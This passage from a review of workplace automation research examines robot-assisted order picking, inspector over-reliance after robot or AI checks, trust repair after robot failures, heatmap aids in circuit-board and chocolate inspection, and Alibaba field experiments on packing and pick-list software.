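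The researchers randomly assigned 88 students to each of four groups. Two groups walked behind the vehicle and two walked in front of it. In each pair, one group had to pick 77 products and the other 231. The vehicle followed the same programmed route at the same speed in every group, although the researchers told students in front of it that it was following them. A pick counted as correct only if both the product and the quantity were right.

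| | Picker follows | Picker leads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, 77 products | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Correct picks, 231 products | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Omitted picks, 77 products | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Omitted picks, 231 products | 11.9% | 1.2% |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 77 products | 2.55 | 1.88 |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 231 products | 2.17 | 1.89 |

Tripling the work made almost no difference to the accuracy of students who led the vehicle. Among those who followed it, accuracy fell by ten percentage points, mostly because they left items on the shelf. The vehicle moved on only when the student tapped the screen to confirm a pick, so the students who followed it were apparently confirming picks they had not made.

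Busy followers made the most mistakes but were less bored than followers with little to do, so a supervisor who judged the arrangement by how engaged people seemed would have preferred the busy group. Leaders reported a lighter workload than followers, even though the researchers had given both groups the same amounts to pick.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the leaders' accuracy to autonomy, which they think gives people a sense of ownership. But leaders may have been more accurate because they could see the next order and prepare for it as they walked. They wore a smartphone on one arm that showed both the current order and the next one, while followers read their orders from a tablet on the back of the vehicle. If the preview explains the difference, a warehouse could give it to followers and leave the robot in front. Repeating the experiment with the next order shown to both groups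 would test this.

This result conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which followers made fewer errors, although Hosseini and colleagues describe the two studies as complementary. When the workload is light, the gap between 91.5% and 93.1% is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the conflict is hard to explain away when the workload is heavy. The new experiment also cannot confirm that leaders are faster, because the researchers did not measure how long people took. Together, the two experiments support only the conclusion that who leads can affect performance, and that the effect on errors depends on the rest of the job.

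The error rates are also a reason for caution in applying the results to experienced staff. Roughly one pick in ten was wrong across the four groups, as one might expect from novices in their first ten minutes. The researchers created the heavy workload by adding products, because safety rules kept them from varying the robot's speed. Pickers such as those in Cheon and Erickson's study of Amazon face a different kind of pressure because they have to keep up an hourly rate.

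### Inspecting a board after a robot has checked it

An inspector who receives a part that a robot has already checked has to decide how carefully to look for defects the robot may have missed. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people look less carefully after a robot's check than when they work alone.

Psychologists use the term social loafing when people put less effort into a task they share with other people than into the same task done alone. It is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Those who came second checked less and less often once they learned that the first person rarely made mistakes.

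The 42 participants in the robot experiment were students aged 22 to 30, who worked for about 90 minutes in return for course credits. They searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Software blurred each picture except for a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board each person uncovered. One group worked alone. The other group received pictures on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the faults, and had to mark any the robot had missed. In fact, the researchers had prepared the marks in advance, and the arm only moved a webcam over trays of boards on the other side of a partition.

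Each of the four blocks had 80 pictures and 24 faults. The robot marked the faults perfectly in the first three blocks but missed five in the fourth. On average, people working alone found 4.23 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

When the robot fails to mark a fault and the inspector also moves on without marking it, the inspector has accepted a wrong output. By this measure, over-reliance in the robot group was 34%. But people working alone missed 15% of the same faults, so the robot accounts for only the difference, about 19 percentage points.

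The statistical evidence for a difference is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The robot was worth having even though the inspectors were less careful. In the last block it marked 19 of the 24 faults, and the robot and an inspector together would have found about 22, provided the inspector left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 19 per block over the whole session. If the inspectors had searched as well as people working alone, the combined total would have been about 23. The less careful searching therefore lost about one fault per block, while removing the robot to keep inspectors alert would lose about three.

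Cymek and colleagues suspect that people kept moving the square but stopped taking in what it uncovered. They compare this with an earlier study in which pilots scanned a cockpit display but didn't notice that the active flight mode was wrong for the situation. Explanations that don't involve a loss of motivation are also possible. By the last block, people in the robot group had gone through 240 pictures with no faults left for them to find, while those working alone had found faults throughout. People who search for something and never find it may get worse at spotting it. The red marks could also have drawn attention away from the rest of the board. A third group, working alone on boards with hardly any faults, would help separate these causes.

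### Over-reliance that a questionnaire could miss

Apart from the missed faults, the two groups looked almost identical. Both uncovered about 90% of each picture and sped up over the session, from around 19 seconds per picture to around 11. Afterwards, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

A trust questionnaire would probably not have revealed the problem either. Anyone who had seen the robot mark 72 faults out of 72 had good reason to call it reliable. It marked 95% of the faults over the whole session, so high trust would have been an accurate judgement of its average performance. People relied on it too much when they searched particular boards, but they seem to have been unaware that their attention had slipped, so they probably could not have reported it in a questionnaire.

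Onnasch and Panayotidis had earlier found the opposite mismatch between self-reports and performance. In their experiment, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a partner. They tended to report the least effort when the partner was a robot, but their output and error counts did not differ. Neither experiment gives much support for using reported effort in place of error counts.

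Engineers have tried to estimate trust from the way people move instead of relying on questionnaires. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, argue that surveys after a task miss changes during it and may not match what people do. In their staged chemical-mixing task, a robot arm helped a person pour chemicals. Sensors recorded where the person's head was pointing, how far they moved, how quickly they reacted and how closely their hand speed matched the arm's. After each new arm movement, the person chose whether they trusted it or the best previous one more. The most accurate model predicted the choice from these measurements 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

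Such a system might let a robot slow down or keep its distance without stopping to ask the person. But Campagna and colleagues trained it on people's stated preferences, so at best it predicts what a person would say about the arm, and people can prefer a movement that is no safer than the alternative. The signals are also ambiguous. Some researchers interpret a lot of movement as a sign of unease, while others have found that people who lack confidence in a robot freeze until it has finished. A head tracker would also have detected little wrong with the circuit-board inspectors, because they uncovered nearly all of every board.

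A factory could measure this kind of over-reliance more directly by adding boards with known faults to the line, leaving them unmarked by the robot, and counting how many the inspectors catch. It could also have the same inspectors check some boards without any robot marking, to see how many faults they miss anyway.

### Faces, voices and the cobot as a new colleague

Cymek and colleagues chose a physical robot over a computer program because people tend to treat machines with bodies more like social partners. Participants saw the arm at work before they started, heard it moving behind the partition and had a photograph of it on their screens. The experiment had no version without the arm, so it cannot show whether a body makes people search less carefully. If the marks alone were enough to make people search less carefully, an inspection camera without an arm would have the same effect.

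Faces and voices make a machine even more human-like. In their review of earlier work, Naderi and colleagues note that human-like features can increase trust, but that too much likeness can make people uncomfortable or distract them. The four-legged robot in their own experiment displayed a glad face and gave a brief spoken confirmation after a success. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Because the robot paired each face with speech, the results do not separate the effect of looking human from the effect of the words. The Colruyt trial also had trouble isolating the effect of eyes.

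Managers can also present a robot as human-like before anyone has seen it. TKI Dinalog describes how the company Nedschroef asked employees to list their most annoying repetitive tasks, telling them it was about to hire a temporary worker who loved such tasks. The employees learned later that the temp was a cobot. By then, according to the project report, most of their distrust had gone.

The story includes no measurements or comparison group. Asking people which tasks they wanted to give up may have done more good than pretending that a person would take over those tasks. Employees who feel tricked might also be less likely to believe the next announcement, which would matter in workplaces where many already doubt what managers tell them about jobs, as the Dutch interviews showed.

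### How trust changes after a failure

Naderi and colleagues measured trust repeatedly over two tasks. In one, participants built a foam-brick wall three columns wide and nine rows high. They worked out how many more bricks they needed and used a web application to send the robot for them. In the other, the robot went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left, which participants needed to know for a short digital task. A failure could therefore delay participants or lead them to a wrong answer, but it could not injure them or lose them a day's pay.

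Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. After the apology, trust recovered by 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. If these percentages are shares of the trust lost, a score that had fallen from 80 to 50 would rise to about 63 in the delivery task and 61 in the counting task.

The recovery was uneven across the questionnaire's 14 statements. Ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated improved most, ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. People seem to have drawn a reasonable distinction, since an apology shows that the robot, or whoever programmed it, recognised the failure, but is no evidence that the next load of bricks will be right. A manager who saw only the total score could mistake warmer feelings towards the robot for renewed confidence in its work.

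The effect of the apology itself is also unclear. The researchers compared the same people's answers at successive moments, and some trust might have returned anyway as the annoyance faded. A comparison with a robot that failed and then stayed silent for the same length of time would help separate the two effects. Younger participants' trust changed more but for a shorter time, people in their mid-twenties kept their regained trust longest, and older participants' trust changed least. With only 30 people split across three age groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

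Naderi and colleagues' review lists promises, denials and explanations as other ways of repairing trust that have often worked. Their experiment tested only the apology, so it cannot show which works best, but an explanation may be better for calibrating trust. Suppose a robot delivers the wrong box because its scanner cannot read a crushed label. A picker who knows this can keep trusting the robot with intact boxes and check the crushed ones. An apology might raise trust in both cases, even though the robot is likely to fail again on crushed boxes. If the aim is calibrated trust, trust should recover fully after a failure only when somebody has fixed the cause.

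Trust after a failure also depends on who gets the blame. In an earlier construction experiment that Naderi and colleagues describe, workers who blamed themselves kept more trust in the robot than workers who blamed the machine. Either explanation can be correct. At a food company in the TKI Dinalog project, palletising robots broke down too often to be profitable, and the cause later turned out to be insufficiently trained staff. Workers there would have had good reason to expect stoppages, but blaming the robots would have missed the need for better training.

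Errors do not always make people more cautious, either. The same review cites studies in which faulty navigation made people less willing to follow a robot's guidance, but also emergency-evacuation experiments in which some people under pressure still followed an unreliable robot. Although warehouse work is very different from an emergency evacuation, workers in the busiest weeks may also have little time to reconsider whether to go along with a machine.

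### Which findings have reached a working site

All these experiments took place in laboratories or mock warehouses. The question of whether the person or the robot should lead is the closest to practice, because warehouses already use both arrangements. *Together, we travel* (Koreis, Loske and Klumpp, 2023) provides evidence on people and robots picking together in retail warehousing. But to find out who should lead, a warehouse would have to run both arrangements with comparable staff and orders. It could do this fairly cheaply by alternating them between shifts. Recording errors as well as speed would also help resolve the conflicting findings on accuracy.

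Hosseini and colleagues call for their experiment to be repeated in a real warehouse, with longer sessions and several people and robots at once. How bored people are after ten minutes does not reliably predict how bored they will be after ten weeks. A picker who has to wait for other people's robots at a crowded shelf also has less freedom than a student alone in a room, whether the person or the robot walks in front.

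The drop in fault detection after a robot's check has not been tested in a factory in this line of work, and Cymek and colleagues call for such a test. They expect a larger effect in the field because people in a laboratory assume they are being watched. The effect could also be smaller, since inspectors may be held responsible for a board that fails, whereas the students lost nothing by missing a faulty one.

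Evidence from working sites on repairing trust is mostly companies' impressions. Metafors, another company in the TKI Dinalog project, trained employees with work-limiting disabilities before cobots arrived, and noticed that reluctance and fear gradually gave way to enthusiasm. Because the cobots had not yet failed anyone, this observation does not show whether trust can be repaired. A laboratory session with a foam wall cannot test whether an apology would still work the tenth time a robot blocked the same aisle.

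## Experiments with AI aids for quality inspection

Researchers can measure reliance more directly in inspection than in other factory tasks, because they can know in advance which parts are defective. In much of this research, they test whether people use an AI's advice better when they can see which area of the image it is based on. Factory workers at Siemens did far better with that information. In simulated chocolate inspection at a German university, the information also helped on average, but people overlooked more faults when the indicated area was wrong.

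### How software scores a part and draws a heatmap

For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) built an image classifier for circuit boards using only pictures of good products, 50 for each of four board types. The classifier compared each new photograph with those pictures using an index of structural similarity, because a pixel-by-pixel difference would give every pixel equal weight. The researchers rescaled the result to a quality score from 0 to 100 and classified boards scoring below 90 as defective.

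This method suits factories because it doesn't need examples of defects first. *Physical Annotation for Automated Optical Inspection* (2025) notes that such examples can be scarce, especially in safety-critical work. The software can also flag new kinds of fault. However, anything unusual lowers the score, so dust or a change in the light can cause a false alarm.

A heatmap shows where a photographed board differs from pictures of good boards. The software scores each pixel by how much it differs, then overlays the photograph with yellow or red for large differences and blue for small ones. If a component is missing, the empty spot should appear yellow or red. A heatmap shows neither the type of defect nor its cause, according to the reading guide in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), so the inspector still has to work out what is wrong.

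Other classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and a separate algorithm is needed to identify which pixels influenced their predictions. One algorithm covers a patch of the image with a grey square, records how much the prediction changes, and repeats this across the image. Others trace the prediction back through the network's layers. Different algorithms can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, so a classifier may correctly reject a part while the heatmap marks an area with no defect.

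According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most industrial papers show heatmaps that mark the right region, but the papers do not test whether those pixels drove the prediction. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, found no method that was best for every purpose. The methods fast enough for a production line tended to locate faults only roughly.

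### Siemens workers with and without heatmaps

Senoner and colleagues ran their experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. The workers inspected images on a screen rather than parts on a running line, although the interface resembled the one they used at work. All 56 people available on one shift took part, including quality engineers and team leaders. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who did exceptionally badly. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' work experience.

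The 48 workers in the final sample each had 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 photographs, making 9,600 assessments in total. Of the photographs, 28 showed defective boards. Workers saw each photograph beside a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. Of the 48 workers, 22 had been randomly assigned to see the score alone and 26 to see the score and a heatmap.

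The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would be right about 86% of them but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
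| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Joint accuracy | 93.3% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

The last row comes from putting the workers' rates into the formula for joint accuracy. The AI was wrong about five of the 200 boards, so *p* = 0.975. For workers with only the score, *u* was 0.065 and *o* was 0.136, which gives 0.975 × 0.935 + 0.025 × 0.864 = 0.933. For workers with heatmaps, the sum is 0.975 × 0.986 + 0.025 × 0.969 = 0.986. At these rates, workers would make about 13 errors per 200 boards with the score alone and three with a heatmap, compared with the AI's five.

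An aid this accurate is hard to improve on, because a person has to override its wrong advice at more than 39 times the rate at which they override its right advice. For workers with only the score, the ratio was about 13, so they did worse than the AI alone. For workers with heatmaps, it was about 69, and 19 of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI.

The workers with heatmaps outperformed the AI because they rejected fewer good boards. Their average rates imply that each worker rejected fewer than one of the 172 good boards, while the AI flagged three. Each worker also approved about two of the 28 defective boards, the same number as the AI. The workers and the AI mostly missed different boards. The workers caught nearly all the defective boards that the AI had passed, but approved about two that it had flagged.

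For Siemens, missing a defect is worse than rejecting a good board. A factory with the same priorities might therefore do better to reject any board that either the AI or the worker rejects. If the workers behaved as they did in the experiment, this rule would let through almost no defects but would reject three or four good boards per 200. A second inspection of the disputed boards could save most of those.

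### How far the Siemens result goes

The difference between the two groups is large, and it barely changes when the analysis includes all 56 people. The evidence on over-reliance is weaker because it comes from the same five photographs that the AI misjudged. Workers with only the score overruled the AI in 95 of 110 decisions on these photographs, and workers with heatmaps did so in 126 of 130. Other AI mistakes could have been much harder to spot.

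Heatmaps did not seem to slow people down, since both groups typically took about five seconds per board. They may even have saved time, because the speed comparison excludes the six people who ran out of time, five of whom had only the score.

No factory workers inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the score alone helped. Senoner and colleagues made this comparison in an online version with 430 lay people, whose balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. Heatmaps therefore helped novices nearly as much as they helped experienced workers, but the novices would have done better still by following the AI every time. In the paper's other experiment, 113 US radiologists also judged chest X-rays more accurately with heatmaps, although they overruled the AI slightly less often when it was wrong.

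### Highlights in the wrong place

The Siemens averages combine results for heatmaps that marked a defect and heatmaps that marked something else. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments at the Dresden University of Technology that distinguished between the two. In each, 30 people from the university's participant pool looked for a small fault in pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. The researchers simulated the AI and placed red boxes by hand as its highlights, instead of using real heatmaps.

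Before each picture of a chocolate, participants saw the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". They then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In one half of the session, a box also appeared whenever the verdict was "faulty". Participants did not know how accurate the verdicts or the boxes were.

Boxes made people faster and more accurate overall. In the first experiment, average decision time fell from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds and errors from 14.3% to 8.7%. The second experiment used only fractures, the kind of fault that people had found hardest to see. Decision time there fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. But the average hides opposite effects, as these error rates from the second experiment show:

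| AI verdict and position of the box | Share of pictures | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault found, box elsewhere | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Good mould passed, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Good mould flagged, box on good chocolate | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two rows show statistically significant differences. Errors nearly disappeared when the box was on the fault and almost doubled when it was in the wrong place. The effects in the first experiment were smaller but in the same direction. Errors fell from 19.3% to 5.0% when the box was right and rose from 17.2% to 27.4% when it was misplaced.

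Eye tracking in the second experiment helps to explain the harm. When the box was misplaced, most people searched beyond it, but not for long enough. Participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault in 54% of these pictures, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when they had no box.

Participants made these mistakes when the AI's "faulty" verdict was correct but its box was in the wrong place. They looked inside the box, found nothing wrong and often concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. Relying too much on the highlight led them to rely too little on the verdict. Someone who accepted every "faulty" message would have judged all these pictures correctly. A factory with this problem could fix the highlights or teach inspectors that a correct verdict can come with a misplaced box.

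### Why both results can hold

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. In the second Dresden experiment, the simulated AI was right for 80% of the pictures. People who saw only its verdict were right about 76% of the time, and people who also saw boxes showing them where to look were right about 88% of the time. At Siemens, too, people did worse than the AI when they had only its verdict and better when they could see where to look.

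How much highlight boxes help depends on how often they are in the right place. When the simulated AI correctly reported a fault, a well-placed box prevented about 31 errors per 100 pictures, and a misplaced one caused about 25. At those rates, boxes would do more good than harm on such pictures unless more than about 55% were misplaced, and in the experiment about 18% were. This calculation assumes that people would use bad boxes in the same way as good ones, but they would probably start ignoring them. Even so, boxes can be misplaced fairly often and still improve average performance. That average would be of little use to a factory whose software is bad at locating the most serious defects.

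The heatmaps also helped the Siemens workers overrule wrong advice, but the boxes in Dresden did not help people do this. One possible reason is that the Siemens software produced a heatmap for every board, including those it passed. A small defect could leave a bright spot without lowering the score below 90, so a worker could still catch it. In Dresden, a fault that the AI missed never had a box. Another possible reason is that the Siemens workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each photograph, so they could quickly check whether a bright spot marked a real difference. To test these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the Siemens task with heatmaps only on flagged boards, or without the reference picture.

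A later Dresden experiment used real heatmaps and a less clear-cut question. Müller and Knoll's *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* asked people whether to keep or discard chocolate bars with visible faults. Heatmaps had no overall effect, but with them people discarded more bars when the fault was large and inconspicuous, and fewer when it was small and conspicuous. This happened only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image. A factory could make that less likely by showing the plain photograph first or beside the heatmap.

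Asking inspectors whether an explanation is helpful may not reveal these problems. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people in an online study judged AI predictions about product defects and rated the accompanying explanations. The system whose explanations were rated slightly more helpful was also substantially more likely to lead people to a wrong verdict with an explanation they found helpful.

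### An inspection aid on a live assembly line

In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, TEKNOPAR, installed on a working line at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A cobot moves a camera over each cooker hood while software checks for surface defects. When the software finds one, it marks the area on a screen and sounds an alert. The operator decides whether to accept or reject the hood.

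After the AI system arrived, the time to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. Operators also reported significantly less mental demand, but their scores for technology readiness, a measure of openness to new technology, fell from 3.18 to 2.88. Several said they felt less involved in the work, and some were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. The study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and it does not report how many operators answered the questionnaires.

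The software was correct about 85% of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the backlit button icons for defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this acceptable for a pilot because the operator checks every area the software flags. These checks catch false alarms, but the operator can find defects the software missed only by looking outside the flagged areas. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the hoods 82% less than before.

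Faster inspection and lower mental demand may mean that the aid relieved inspectors of tiring work, or that they checked less, as Cymek and colleagues found when people inspected after a robot. To tell which, the factory would need to know how many defects left the station before and after the change, and the study does not report this.

### When one part in a thousand is bad

Defects were far more common in the experiments than on most production lines. They appeared in 14% of the Siemens images and two-thirds of the Dresden images. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably had little effect on their comparison, because both groups saw the same boards. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the AI would help as much on a line where inspectors rarely see a defect.

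If the Siemens AI kept the same error rates on a line where one board in a thousand was defective, then out of 100,000 boards it would flag about 93 of the 100 defective ones and about 1,740 good ones. One in twenty flagged boards would be defective, compared with nine in ten in the experiment.

An inspector who rechecked the boards that the AI had passed would find a defect in about one in 14,000. At five seconds a board, that is almost 20 hours of searching for each defect, even if the inspector never overlooked one. Rechecking would be a waste of time for most chocolate bars but perhaps not for a brake controller. Depending on the product, an inspector who looks only at flagged boards may therefore be using their time well.

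The inspector also has very little chance to learn how often the AI misses defects. If nobody notices a missed defect, the board looks like another correct pass, so the AI's misses can make it seem more reliable. To be 95% confident that the AI misses fewer than 5% of defects, somebody would have to see it catch 59 in a row. At one defect per thousand boards, they would have to go through about 59,000 boards and use another method to determine whether each was defective. Even the Siemens test leaves the miss rate uncertain, because two misses out of 28 defects are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

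People also get worse at recognising what they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them, although they knew the proportion in advance. Inspecting circuit boards is a different task, and the students had no feedback during the main part of the experiment. But other researchers have found the same tendency in baggage screening and radiology, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to examining blood cells.

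Adding more inspectors does not necessarily solve the problem. If each inspector is more likely to miss a defect than to catch it, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. Epping and colleagues found this when they combined the students' answers. Rejecting a part whenever any inspector objects would catch more defects but also scrap more good parts.

A more promising remedy is to change what inspectors practise on. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. People also labelled test images, mixed in with the others, and learned whether they had been right. When half the test images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

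A factory that tests its inspectors by mixing known defects into the line could also train them by revealing the answer after each one. Defects that the AI had missed would be especially useful, because they would show inspectors where its advice was weak. The known defects would have to be common enough to keep inspectors alert, but not so common that they began rejecting good parts. The experiment does not show what proportion would be right when only one part in a thousand has a real defect.

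After two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) recommend in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* that factories keep a searchable record of past defects and AI mistakes. They also suggest that when the AI is unsure about a part, inspectors should see similar past cases with both the AI's and people's verdicts. They worry that inspectors who depend on automation may gradually lose the ability to question it, but they have not yet tested whether their design prevents this.

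## Field experiments with warehouse software that tells people what to do

Much warehouse software gives instructions rather than a verdict, which is what an inspection aid offers. It tells people which items to put in a box, which goods to collect next or which part to take off a shop's shelves. In three field experiments, researchers varied the instructions, who seemed to give them, or whether people could overrule them, while staff worked on real orders and stock. The researchers assigned orders, workers or shops at random, so the experiments are good evidence about output and profit. They are weaker evidence about whether people followed the right instructions, because only the stock experiment measured the gains or losses from overrides.

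### Why packers chose a different box

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. The aim is to leave as little empty space in the box as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box than recommended. These departures made packing slower.

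Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the software lacks and uses it to find a better solution. For example, the software might treat a padded jacket as a rigid block, while the packer can see that it will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. For example, the software may choose a box that nine items barely fit into, and a packer with other orders waiting may give up looking for the right arrangement. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives large numbers of items and unusual shapes as reasons packers might not arrange a box as instructed.

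The two kinds need different remedies. If packers know that jackets squash, the company can add this to the software's product data. If they can't find the arrangement, the software should give an easier instruction, because better data won't help. An override log alone doesn't show which remedy is needed. The size of the box the packer chose is a clue, but a packer might take a larger one either because the arrangement was too difficult or because the catalogue understated the size of an item. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reports that managers have been bypassing new staffing software, and a log of their overrides would have the same limitation.

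Complexity deviations also make it harder to say what counts as under-reliance. A packer who switches to a larger box has rejected good advice if advice is good whenever the items fit in the recommended box. But if it takes two minutes to work out how to fit them in, the advice was poor for a warehouse that wants orders out quickly.

### One package through both algorithms

Suppose a customer orders a frying pan, two jars of coffee, an umbrella and a raincoat. Alibaba's original algorithm chooses box 3 because these items would fill it best. Everything fits if the pan lies flat, the umbrella runs diagonally across it and the jars stand on either side of the handle. The packer tries this, but one jar sticks out. After a second failed attempt, the packer moves everything to box 4, which is larger, and the order leaves perhaps 30 seconds late.

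The new algorithm, which Sun and colleagues call "human-centric", adds a machine-learning estimate of how likely a packer is to switch to a larger box. Such a model can learn from records of what past packages contained, which box the software recommended and whether the packer switched. For this order, the model predicts a high chance of a switch, so the algorithm treats the package as "targeted" and changes the instruction to box 4 before the packer sees it. The packer then fills that box at the first attempt.

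A simplified calculation shows why the algorithm should do this for only some packages. Let *q* be the chance that the packer switches, *c* the extra cost of the larger box and *t* the cost of the time lost in switching. If the software recommends the smaller box, the expected extra cost is *q*(*c* + *t*), because a packer who switches loses time and uses the larger box as well. If the software recommends the larger box from the start, the extra cost is *c*, whatever the packer would have done. The larger box is therefore the cheaper recommendation when

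*q* > *c*/(*c* + *t*).

If the larger box costs 2 cents more and a switch wastes 6 cents' worth of time, the software should recommend the larger box only when the chance of a switch is above 25%. For the frying-pan order, with a 40% chance of a switch, recommending box 3 would cost an extra 3.2 cents on average and recommending box 4 would cost an extra 2 cents. For an order with a 10% chance, the figures would be 0.8 cents and 2 cents, so the software should keep recommending the smaller box.

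The model can predict a switch without identifying the packer's reason. If packers keep switching boxes because the catalogue has the wrong measurements for a frying pan, the model can learn to predict a switch whenever an order includes that pan. The packers would then get a suitable box, although the catalogue would still be wrong.

### What the packing trial found

The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to an abstract on co-author Van Mieghem's Northwestern University page. The researchers randomly assigned each order to the original algorithm or the new one. Among targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%.

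Avoided switches probably account for only part of the time saved. The switching rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, so if nothing else had saved time, each avoided switch would have saved 79% of the average packing time for a targeted package (4.5 divided by 5.7). A switch might add that much time if the packer has to unpack everything and start again, but it seems more likely that larger boxes also saved time for packers who would have managed with the smaller one, because they no longer had to search for a tight arrangement.

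The saving across the whole warehouse was much smaller than 4.5%. Packers departed from the original instructions for 5.8% of all packages and switched to larger boxes for 29.5% of the targeted ones. Targeted packages could therefore have made up at most about 20% of the total (5.8 divided by 29.5), even if every departure involved one. A 4.5% saving on a fifth of packages is about 0.9% overall, or somewhat more if targeted packages take longer than average to pack. Because Alibaba is so large, the potential saving is still more than $2.6 million a year according to Miller, and more than $3 million according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020).

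The two articles also differ on material costs. The university's announcement credits the algorithm with reducing them, while Miller writes that they may rise but that the time saved is worth more. Miller's account fits the method better. With the original instructions, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of targeted packages. If the new algorithm recommends larger boxes for all of these, many will ship with more cardboard and empty space than they needed.

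Greater trust is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers randomised orders and not workers. A packer would normally have handled packages from both algorithms, with no obvious reason to think they came from different systems. A packer who began to trust the software more would therefore have followed more instructions from both. The difference between the two sets of packages must come mainly from the instructions themselves, which were easier to carry out.

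### Pick lists from a person or a machine

In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) kept the rule for assigning work the same but changed who seemed to be applying it. Their 15-day experiment in 2019 involved 50 pickers at an Alibaba warehouse. The pickers earned an hourly wage and worked through lists of about 20 items, getting a new list each time they finished one. According to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, pickers care about who gets which list because some include heavier goods or longer walks.

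Half the pickers scanned a barcode with a handheld device, which displayed a list assigned by an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who appeared to have a say in assigning them but was secretly following the same algorithm (Olin Business School, 2021). The researchers made sure that the lists were equally difficult in both groups, but did not tell the pickers this. All the pickers then read the items from a device and worked in the same way.

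The pickers who scanned a barcode were 17.9% more productive, based on the number of items on each list and the time taken, or 15.6% after adjusting for the workers' characteristics, the time of day and the workload. They also rated the way the machine assigned work as fairer than other pickers rated assignment by a person, by about one standard deviation (0.94 to 1.02). If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical picker in the machine group gave a higher rating than about five in six of those who got their lists from a person.

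Bai and colleagues conclude that pickers worked faster because they thought they were being treated more fairly. In support, UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gains were largest among the pickers most sensitive to fairness. However, each group had only about 25 people, so splitting them by sensitivity leaves a dozen or so in each subgroup.

Scanning a barcode also differs from taking a list from a person in ways unrelated to fairness. A picker might feel more closely watched by the device, or chat with the person handing out the lists and return to work in less of a hurry. The researchers could have tested this by adding a third group, whose distributor openly read out the algorithm's choices. These pickers would still have dealt with a person but had little reason to suspect favouritism.

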